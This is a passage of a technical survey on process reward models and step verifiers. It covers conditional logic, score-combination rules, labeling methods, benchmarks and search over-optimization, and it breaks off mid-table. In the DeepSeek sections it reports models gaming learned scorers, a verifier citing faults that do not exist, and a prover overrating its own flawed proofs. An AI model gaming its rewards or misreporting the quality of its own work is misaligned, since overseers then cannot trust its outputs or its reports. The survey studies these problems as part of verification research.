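*The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) gives an example, about an election between Brown and Smith, in which chaining fails. One premise is that if Smith dies before the vote, Brown will win. The other is that if Brown wins, Smith will retire. Together they seem to imply that if Smith dies before the vote, Smith will retire. Someone could reasonably accept both premises, but nobody would accept the conclusion.

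Adams explains such cases by treating the probability of "if A, then C" as the probability of C given A. In an example with 1,000 equally likely ways the election could go, Brown wins in 500. Smith dies before the election in 5 of those 500 and retires in the other 495. He doesn't die before the election in any of the cases where Brown loses.

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| If Brown wins, Smith will retire | 495/500 = 0.99 |
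| If Smith dies, Brown will win | 5/5 = 1 |
| If Smith dies, Smith will retire | 0/5 = 0 |

The lower of the two premises' probabilities is 0.99, and subtracting their total uncertainty from 1 also gives a lower limit of 0.99. But the conclusion's probability is 0. Suppes's result doesn't apply here because the argument isn't valid in Adams's logic.

How far such a chain can go wrong depends on how unusual its starting point is. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, show that the probabilities of the two links alone put no limit on the conclusion's probability. A limit appears once a third number is known. Let *x* be the probability of C given B, let *y* be the probability of B given A, and let *t* be the probability of A given that at least one of A and B is true. Then

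P(C given A) ≥ *xy* − (1 − *t*)(1 − *x*)/*t*

whenever the right-hand side is positive. In the election example, *t* is 5/500, or 0.01, and the right-hand side is exactly 0. If *t* were 0.1, the conclusion would have a probability of at least 0.90, and if *t* were 0.5, at least 0.98. Chaining is therefore fairly safe unless A is a rare special case of B, in which case A may be one of B's exceptions.

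*On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) shows that chaining also works if A is one of the premises. Anyone who learns that Smith has died will stop believing that Smith would retire if Brown won, so the premises can't all be probable together. The RuleTaker proof about Bob has this protection because it starts from the stated fact that Bob is big. Many EntailmentBank hypotheses lack it. For example, "Planting trees prevents soil from washing away" is a general claim, much like "if people plant trees, the soil will stay in place", and a chain of such claims can fail because of an exception.

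Adding a premise can also undo an everyday inference. In another of Adams's examples, "If Brown wins, Smith will retire" is acceptable, but "If Brown wins and Smith dies before the election, Smith will retire" is not. Gilio and colleagues also give a lower bound for this case. If C has probability *x* given A, and the new premise B has probability *y* given A, then C has a probability of at least (*x* + *y* − 1)/*y* given both A and B. When *x* is 0.99 and B is expected, with *y* at 0.9, the bound is about 0.99. Smith's death has a probability of only 0.01 given that Brown wins, so the bound falls to 0.

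This is a particular problem for a verifier that reads one step in isolation. In strict logic, extra information never makes a valid step invalid, so a checker needs only the premises and the conclusion. But an everyday inference may depend on other facts. Suppose the supporting facts in the soil example also included "The planters stripped the grass from the slope to make room for the trees." A careful reader would hesitate to conclude that planting trees decreases soil erosion. The NLProofS verifier would give that step the same score, because the new sentence isn't one of the step's premises.

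In Adams's logic, an inference is valid if the conclusion's uncertainty can never exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For statements without "if", this accepts the same arguments as classical logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. For conditional statements it accepts fewer, and chaining and adding premises are no longer valid in general. Adams notes that failures like these are hard to find in mathematics, which he attributes to its stricter standard for asserting anything. Chaining conditionals is safe when none of them has exceptions.

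### Why use the minimum anyway?

The minimum suits a search better than its meaning as a probability would suggest. One advantage is that it depends only on the order of the step scores. Take one proof with two steps at 0.9 and another with steps at 0.8 and 1. Now suppose that the scores are too high, and that correcting them turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.65 but leaves 1 unchanged. The minimum prefers the first proof both before and after the correction. The product prefers the first proof before it (0.81 to 0.80) and the second one after it (0.65 to 0.49). A verifier whose scores are badly calibrated but in the right order therefore does no harm to a ranking by minimum. (In NLProofS the benefit is only partial, because averaging with the prover's likelihood comes first.)

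The minimum also works well with shared premises. If a sentence derived with a score of 0.8 supports two branches of a proof, multiplying along both branches counts the same doubt twice and gives at most 0.64. But that derivation is either valid in both branches or in neither, so if all the other steps are certain, the correct score is 0.8, which is what the minimum gives.

Its main weakness appears when proofs differ in length:

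| Rule | Six steps at 0.95 | One step at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 1 minus the sum of errors | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Only the minimum ranks the longer proof higher, and that ranking is right only if errors in the six steps nearly always occur together. But a proof may be long just because it spells out the reasoning. Splitting one step into two shouldn't make an argument less credible, and with a perfect verifier it wouldn't, because each smaller step would get a higher score. But if the verifier gives 0.95 to almost any reasonable step, the product is higher for proofs that leave steps out.

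Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured a related effect in mathematics. Each test began with 32 solutions to a problem. Zheng deleted a step from one solution, rescored it, replaced another candidate with the shortened version, and checked whether the top-ranked solution changed. Across 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, it changed more often when solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the minimum, by 10 percentage points on average. The gap between the product and the geometric mean was about the same. The geometric mean removes the effect of length by taking the *n*th root of the product for a solution with *n* steps.

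This instability doesn't necessarily lead to more wrong answers. With one widely used scoring model and no deleted steps, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions to 121 of 500 grade-school problems, yet each selected a correct answer to 447. On 500 harder problems, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. Comparisons that include the minimum are no more decisive. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but adopts the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. All these tests count correct final answers. Since a solution can reach a correct answer through an invalid step, the tests are weak evidence about which rule best identifies valid proofs.

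How to combine step scores also depends on what each score estimates. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the product and the minimum are appropriate when each score estimates whether a step is correct. If a score instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last step's score already reflects the earlier steps, so combining the scores makes little sense.

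Taking the minimum is the right rule in some logics, such as standard fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. If "the slope is steep" is true to degree 0.8 and "the soil is loose" is true to degree 0.7, then "the slope is steep and the soil is loose" is true to degree 0.7. Probabilities don't work like this, because the probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B are related as well as on their separate probabilities. A strict proof step is either valid or not, so a score of 0.7 reflects uncertainty about whether the step is valid, not partial validity.

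Possibilistic logic is a closer match because it deals with doubt. It ranks situations by how surprising they would be, and the certainty of a statement is how surprising its least surprising exception would be. Any exception to "A and B" is an exception to A or to B, so "A and B" is as certain as the less certain of A and B. If the scores in NLProofS are rankings of this kind, taking the minimum combines them correctly. But then we can't infer from a certainty of 0.95 how often a proof is valid, and a thousand slight doubts lower the certainty no more than one does, as in the lottery.

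The difference matters when a program has to accept or reject a proof instead of choosing between two. With a threshold of 0.9, the minimum rule accepts a proof with ten steps that each score 0.9, even though the chance that every step is valid could be as low as 0. To guarantee a chance of at least 0.9 without assuming anything about how the errors are related, the ten error probabilities must add up to no more than 0.1, so the average step score must be at least 0.99.

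## How are steps scored in mathematics and other open-ended reasoning?

A process reward model, the kind of step verifier used in mathematics, usually takes as input the problem and everything written so far, not just the premises and conclusion of one step. It needs the full text because a free-form solution rarely shows which earlier lines a step depends on. The score is also harder to interpret, since a low one could mean that the latest step is wrong, that an earlier step was wrong, or that the solution is unlikely to reach the right answer.

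### A solution with no list of premises

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a useful example in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step. The problem asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small language model wrote a solution that goes roughly like this:

1. The cosine function repeats every 360°.
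2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. The cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The first error is in step 3. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula in step 3 misstates this symmetry and gets the sign wrong. Since 208° is 28° above 180°, it has the same cosine as 152°, which is 28° below, so the right answer is 152.

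Step 4 is true. NLProofS could give it a high step score, but the minimum rule would carry the low score of step 3 forward. A process reward model doesn't separately record what step 4 depends on, so its developers have to decide whether the score should describe step 4 alone or the whole solution up to that point. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the first error.

A model that reads everything can detect an extra fact that invalidates an everyday inference, such as the stripped grass in the soil example. But its score applies to only one partial solution. If two solutions derive cos 568° = cos 208°, a program can't simply move the better derivation from one to the other, as NLProofS can in its proof graph.

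*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) restores the missing structure by training a process reward model on symbolic chains in which each step includes its supporting facts, the rule applied and the conclusion. The model still reads the earlier steps, and the lowest step score is the solution's score.

Even the boundaries between steps are uncertain. Programs often treat each paragraph as a step, but some models write many short fragments and others put a whole argument in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide every solution again to make the steps more uniform.

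### Human marks on each step

OpenAI published PRM800K, the best-known collection of human labels, in 2023. It contains 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). Under the instructions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labelers mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative.

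Under these rules, a labeler would probably mark steps 1 and 2 of the cosine solution positive and step 3 negative. Step 4 would get no label, because labeling stopped at the first negative step in the project's second phase, which produced about 95% of the data. In the first phase, labelers could continue past bad steps by writing their own, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but barely advanced the solution.

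In the second phase, a program ranked solutions with the current process reward model and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The labels therefore covered mistakes that the model was likely to accept. The NLProofS verifier was trained on artificially damaged steps and had no such examples.

These labels measure both whether a step is valid and whether it is easy to verify. If a step correctly multiplies two ten-digit numbers without showing any work, a labeler could mark it negative even though it is valid.

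### Counting successful continuations

Math-Shepherd, an influential system from 2024, replaced the human labeler with sampling. A language model starts from a partial solution and finishes it several times, and a program counts how many of these continuations reach the known right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a version with eight continuations per step. Here is how it might label the cosine solution, with invented counts:

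| Solution so far | Continuations that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct |

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is "correct" if at least one does. In the second row, one continuation might fix the mismatch between the formula and the sentence about symmetry, and reach 152. Steps 1 to 3 would then be a viable prefix, meaning a partial solution that can still lead to a correct answer, so the program would label step 3 correct although it is wrong.

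On hard problems, the program also often labels a valid step incorrect because all eight continuations fail. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, this happens with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Requiring more than one success would mislabel even more valid steps. The Qwen team tried every threshold from one success in eight upwards and got the best results by accepting a single success.

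Sampling is still used because it needs only a way to check the final answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it to train a scorer for reasoning about software tests. It labels most steps by comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it. People checked 450 of these labels and corrected 46.

### Written critiques

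A language model can also judge a step by writing a critique of it. For step 3, the model might substitute θ = 0 into the formula, which gives cos 0° = cos 180°, or 1 = −1. A program would then extract the label "incorrect" from the end of the critique. This method doesn't need a known answer or any continuations, but the model has to understand the mathematics.

The Qwen team trained models of the same size on labels from all three sources, then tested how well each model found the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The scores run from 0 to 100.

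| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, original Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Written critiques, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human marks, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because the solutions were the same and only the labels differed. Human labels did best with the least data. Continuations also gave weak labels for this purpose in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), where a model trained on those labels scored 27.7.

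The Qwen team then kept a solution only if the continuations and the critique agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the rest worked about as well as the full set of critique labels.

Critiques have become a standard source of labels, though their quality varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching for documents. People who checked 50 of the system's solutions agreed with 84% of the step labels. A second check compared the labels with those of a stronger language model. Agreement was high on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but low on intermediate reasoning steps (0.12). For intermediate steps, the labelers had to decide whether the step added useful new information, which depends on relevance as much as validity.

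Many newer verifiers also write a critique of each step they score. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes four short analyses per step: whether the step fits the earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it serves the original problem, and whether it is itself correct. The verifier then gives a verdict, which becomes part of its input for the next step. To train it, a larger language model inserted mistakes, such as calculation errors and contradictions, into correct solutions and wrote analyses of them. These mistakes cover more kinds of error than the damaged steps used for NLProofS.

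*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without step labels, using a language model's judgments about where the first error occurs.

### Valid steps and promising solutions

The three sources of labels don't all measure the same thing. Human marks and critiques mostly concern the step itself, while continuations measure the chance that someone will reach the right answer from there. The two can differ in either direction:

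- **True but useless:** "568 is an even number" is certainly true. If a weak model solves the cosine problem one time in ten, adding this sentence leaves its chance of success at about 0.1.
- **Wrong but recoverable:** Step 3 is false. A stronger model might notice the mistake nearly every time and still reach 152, so the chance of success could be 0.9.

Unlike a step's validity, the chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Replacing the weak model with the strong one could change the label of step 3 from incorrect to correct, even though the text of the solution stays the same.

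Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions whose final answers were correct:

| Source of problems | Solutions with a right answer but a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition problems | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad-level problems | 51.8% |

The solutions came from 2024 open models, so the percentages may be quite different for current models. The results still show why a correct answer is weak evidence of valid steps, especially when the problem is hard.

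Models trained on continuation labels are poor at finding wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. The Qwen team tested verifiers on the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in only 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sources, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human marks. Continuation labels did slightly better on the usual measure, in which the verifier chooses among eight complete solutions and only the final answer counts. The model trained on Qwen's continuation labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the model trained on human marks, so a verifier can score higher on this measure while being worse at checking reasoning.

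One way to reduce the confusion is to use more than two labels. *VersaPRM* (2025) sorts steps into good, OK and bad, where an OK step may be correct but redundant, such as one that restates earlier information. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) instead scores the solution before and after a step and rates the step by the difference. A true but useless sentence should then barely change the score, while a serious mistake should lower it.

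A model may also correct its own earlier mistake. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate whether a solution currently contains an unresolved error. For each step *t*, their model predicts a break probability *α*ₜ, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability *β*ₜ, that it fixes a faulty one. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the solution is valid after step *t*, then

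*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − *α*ₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)*β*ₜ

Suppose that *p* has fallen to 0.1 after the cosine solution's sign error, and a later step corrects the formula and rewrites cos 208° as cos 152°. With a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, *p* rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.905. The minimum of the step scores would have stayed low whatever came later. When Gan and colleagues removed the repair term, average accuracy in a search guided by the scores fell from 72.2% to 68.9%.

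The minimum step score suits a finished proof, where the conclusion depends on every step. It is less suitable for a transcript in which the writer tries something, rejects it and starts again, because the answer doesn't depend on the rejected step. NLProofS avoids this problem by extracting only the steps that lead to the hypothesis.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench asks a verifier to name the first wrong step or say that there isn't one. If *a* is its accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on correct ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

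F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

This measure penalizes a verifier that nearly always gives the same verdict. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen team's model trained on Math-Shepherd data recognized 95% of the correct solutions as correct but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so it scored 7.7.

These are average scores over the four sources of problems:

| Verifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024 | 61.9 |
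| Qwen's process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 |
| GPRM, 4 billion parameters | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 75.8 |
| Qwen's process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 | 87.9 |

The GPRM results date from November 2026. They are good for models of that size, but o1-mini, a general model without specific training in scoring steps, did much better two years earlier. The comparisons include none of the leading general models of 2026, so the table is better evidence about small verifiers that need little compute than about the best performance now possible.

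The larger GPRM model found the first error in 62% to 73% of flawed solutions, depending on the source, and passed 77% to 93% of the correct ones. Its failures include cases where it detected an error but marked the wrong step. Such a mistake matters a great deal in a search that keeps everything before the marked step, though it might do no harm in a program that only has to reject flawed solutions.

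The benchmark probably leaves out the hardest cases. Three experts had to agree on the first error, and Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more when the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed only 48% of the time.

PRMBench, another test of step verifiers, scores different kinds of error separately. The larger GPRM model scored 74.6 overall, compared with 70.3 for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model. One of the GPRM model's weaker results was 64.8 on circular reasoning. Free-form text has no proof graph to rule out circular arguments, so the verifier has to recognize them.

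Zhang and colleagues attribute much of GPRM's performance to reading later steps, since a step that looks like a mistake may prove useful later in the solution. Without those steps, the smaller model's ProcessBench score fell from 72.3 to 56.3 at an early stage of training. But GenPRM, a 7-billion-parameter verifier, also scored 74.3, so a verifier can reach this level without reading later steps.

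Later steps aren't available during a search, so GPRM's program has to complete each candidate before scoring it. This increased the text processed by 72%, while average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.6% to 55.0%. Because of the completion, the score depends partly on how one continuation used the step, which brings back some of the confusion between a valid step and a promising solution.

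A verifier can also report how far to trust its own score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to predict a score *μ* and a second number *κ*, which is high when the score is reliable. Its program then subtracts half of the standard deviation:

adjusted score = *μ* − 0.5 × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*) / (*κ* + 1))

A step's score of 0.8 drops to 0.70 if *κ* is 3, but only to about 0.78 if *κ* is 63. This helps with doubtful steps that happen to score high, provided the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate.

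### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

Laboratories also wanted to use step scores as rewards when training models to reason. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by rewarding correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists process reward models, which score individual steps, among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to score well without reasoning well, so the developers have to keep retraining the scorer.

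Guo and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many continuations and uses a trained model to estimate their value. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess position has legal moves, so they limited how much the search could branch at each point. With this limit, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The model that estimated value was also hard to train, so they couldn't reproduce AlphaGo's cycle, in which better estimates improve play and better play improves the estimates.

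This is evidence about using step scores in large-scale training, where Guo and colleagues say the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. They also say that process reward models are good at choosing among several finished answers and can help guide a search. They give no measurements for the failed attempts, and they say the failures don't show that the methods can't work.

R1 became very good at reaching right answers without step rewards, solving 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition. But a reward for the final answer is the same whether the solution is valid or lucky, and it is no use for a problem that asks for a proof.

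### Models that check their own proofs

DeepSeek returned to learned verification in November 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model that writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier reads a complete proof, describes any faults and grades it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The system needs no definition of a step, although the verifier is instructed to examine the key steps in its written analysis.

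Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned rewards for matching their grades. But it could still earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while reporting a fault that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores, so they are weak evidence of how much the analyses improved.

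The prover then learned to grade its own work. For each problem, it wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the prover's own grade is to the verifier's, and on the meta-verifier's judgment. If the meta-verifier is fully satisfied, the rewards are:

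| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The training always rewards the prover more for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. Before this training, the prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

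As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. A program ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any faults the verifier reported. If enough analyses with the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If the checks confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

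For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It rewrote the best ones to address the faults it found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

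Repeated checking works well if the verifier sometimes detects a flaw. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching it, 64 checks would miss it about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier made the same mistake every time, 64 checks would be no better than one.

We know less about how accurately the verifier grades proofs than about how well the whole system performs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with those of experts, but give no figure. They also compared their prover with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems using their own verifier as the judge, which favors a prover trained to satisfy that verifier. The contest results are better evidence because people graded them. On the problems the system fully solved, its proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. But these results cover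 only 24 problems from three competitions.

### The case for step rewards

Grading whole answers can leave a model with nothing to learn from when a problem is too hard for it. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average, so the answers all get the same reward if they are all wrong. A step score could still distinguish an answer that failed in its last line from one that was wrong from the start.

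Gan and colleagues tested this by using step scores only when every sampled answer was wrong. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after training:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 59.2 |
| Final answers only | 63.0 |
| Added step scores from a model trained on human marks | 59.0 |
| Added step scores from Qwen's process reward model | 63.3 |
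| Added step scores from Gan and colleagues' model | 65.4 |

The last row gives limited support for step rewards. Almost every other step scorer tested gave no worthwhile gain, and the one trained on human marks erased all the gains from rewarding final answers. The 2.4-point gain came entirely from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five sets combined, the model did slightly worse than with final-answer rewards alone. Step scores should help most on hard tests like AIME, where a model often gets every attempt at a problem wrong, but each AIME exam has only 15 problems.

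The same experiments suggest that finding errors depends more on human marks, while predicting success depends more on outcome labels. Gan and colleagues trained their scorer on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labeled only by outcome. With outcome labels alone, the scorer was almost as good at choosing among finished solutions (74.2% against 74.4%), but its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. With PRM800K's human marks alone, it was much worse at guiding a search.

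### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent that uses software tools also works in steps, but each step is usually an action, such as a command to copy a file. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *ToolPRMBench* to test how well models score such actions. Each of its 984 cases contains the user's request, everything the agent has done so far, descriptions of the tools, and two possible next actions. The scorer must choose the better action, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

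In one case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The agent could call the copy command with the files' full paths, which matches what the user wants, but in this environment the command works only on files in the current folder. The better action is to change folders first. Whether either action is right depends on the tool's rules and the current state of the computer, not on whether it follows from premises.

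The cases come from four existing collections, two of which also supplied training data for Li and colleagues' own scorer, ToolPRM:

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM, best version | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

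Math-Shepherd and two other scorers trained for mathematics did little better than guessing. ToolPRM had the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two collections it trained on. The two general models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, did better than ToolPRM on GTA and ToolTalk, which it had not trained on. On BFCL, oddly, both did worse than chance, even though they were two of the three models that Li and colleagues used to check the labels.

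A good score on this test seems to matter in practice. When Li and colleagues used the scorers to choose among eight attempts at a task, the more accurate scorers improved the agent's results more, while those below 50% often made the results worse.

Training on mathematics can be useful for judging agents. The larger version of GPRM, which was trained on mathematical solutions, found the earliest mistake in 54% of failed agent runs on another benchmark, compared with 45% for a debugging method based on GPT-4.1. GPRM was given the complete run, including what happened after the mistake, whereas a scorer in ToolPRMBench has to judge an action before seeing its effects.

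## What does a larger search do to the verifier's mistakes?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates tends to keep those the verifier has overrated. A larger search finds more good candidates but also more overrated bad ones, and the outcome depends on which score highest. In experiments with small language models, verifier-guided search beat plain sampling when each produced one solution per problem, but did worse when each produced dozens.

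Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of invalid steps and its errors are independent. If a prover proposes ten invalid steps, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is about 10%. With 100 invalid steps, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The proportion of valid proposals matters too. Suppose only one proposal in 100 is valid, and the verifier accepts 90% of the valid ones and 1% of the invalid ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 90 valid steps and 99 invalid ones. More than half of the accepted steps are invalid, although the verifier classified about 99% of the proposals correctly.

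NLProofS is exposed to this problem because its proof graph keeps the highest-scoring derivation of each sentence. A longer search can raise the hypothesis's score but never lower it, even if the new proof is invalid. A proof score of 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence of a valid proof after a thousand proposals than after ten.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out how often a search makes the wrong choice. They consider a greedy search, which generates several candidate continuations and keeps only the one with the highest score. Some candidates are viable prefixes, which can still lead to the correct answer, and the rest are not. They assume that

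score = true value + bias + noise

The bias can differ between candidates but has a fixed limit. The noise is independent for each candidate and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If there are *m* viable candidates and *n* non-viable ones, their Theorem 1 states that for any number λ,

P(wrong choice) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ᵐ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ⁿ]

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Γ is the largest score advantage of any viable candidate over any non-viable one, including bias but not noise. The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable candidate stays below λ. The second is the probability that the noise on at least one non-viable candidate exceeds Γ + λ. If both events happen, a non-viable candidate has the highest score.

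For example, a step might have one viable candidate, with an advantage of two standard deviations, and 31 non-viable ones. At a cutoff of λ = 0, the first factor, the chance that the viable candidate scores below the cutoff, is 0.5. The second, the chance that at least one non-viable candidate scores above it, is 1 − 0.977³¹, or about 0.51. Their product gives the search at least a 25% chance of choosing wrongly in this step.

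The bound is quite loose. If every non-viable candidate trails by exactly two standard deviations, we can calculate the actual probability:

| Non-viable candidates, against one viable | Bound at cutoff 0 | Actual chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 7 | 7% | 29% |
| 31 | 25% | 52% |
| 127 | 47% | 71% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. It ranks a single pair correctly 92% of the time, but when choosing among 32 candidates of which only one is good, it picks a wrong one more than half the time.

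A larger search usually finds more viable candidates too, so this doesn't prove that larger searches are worse. With four viable candidates out of 128, the same proportion as one in 32, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 52% to 29%. Joo and Klabjan also say that more candidates help only if the gain in viable ones outweighs the growing risk from overrated ones. Under their assumptions, the danger is greatest when the language model rarely produces a viable continuation.

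Systematic errors are harder to outweigh. Suppose 1% of proposals contain a particular mistake that the verifier always scores above any correct step. A pool of 32 candidates includes that mistake 28% of the time, and a pool of 256 includes it 92% of the time. Adding more correct candidates wouldn't help, because the mistake would outrank them all.

### Longer solutions and wider beams

A greedy search has to choose correctly at every step, so the risk of failure grows with each one. If each step has a 25% chance of a wrong choice, the search stays on a viable path through ten steps only about 6% of the time. Even with a 2% chance per step, it would lose the path in 45% of 30-step solutions. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise doesn't increase in later steps, since the outcome becomes easier to predict near the end.

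This argument treats a wrong choice as irreversible. Taken literally, that is too strict, because almost any partial solution can still reach the right answer if the model later corrects the mistake. The result is more useful if "non-viable" means a partial solution from which the model has almost no chance of recovering.

A beam search of width *w* keeps the *w* highest-scoring candidates at each step, so it loses every viable candidate only if at least *w* non-viable ones outscore them all. In the example with 31 non-viable candidates, choosing the best cutoff for each width gives a lower bound on the chance of this loss of 29% for a width of one and 12% for a width of four. The wider beam helps, but the calculation assumes independent noise. Similar partial solutions probably receive similar scores, so one error can let several non-viable candidates into the beam.

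### Guided search and repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K's grade-school problems and the harder MATH collection. One type of verifier was a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The other was a value model, trained only on final answers, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

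Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution has the right answer. With one solution per problem, guided search had higher coverage on both GSM8K and MATH, but by 32 solutions its coverage was lower in every case. On GSM8K, for example, search with the process reward model began more than 20 points ahead and ended about 5 points behind.

The table shows how much coverage guided search gained or lost, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath on MATH problems:

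| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
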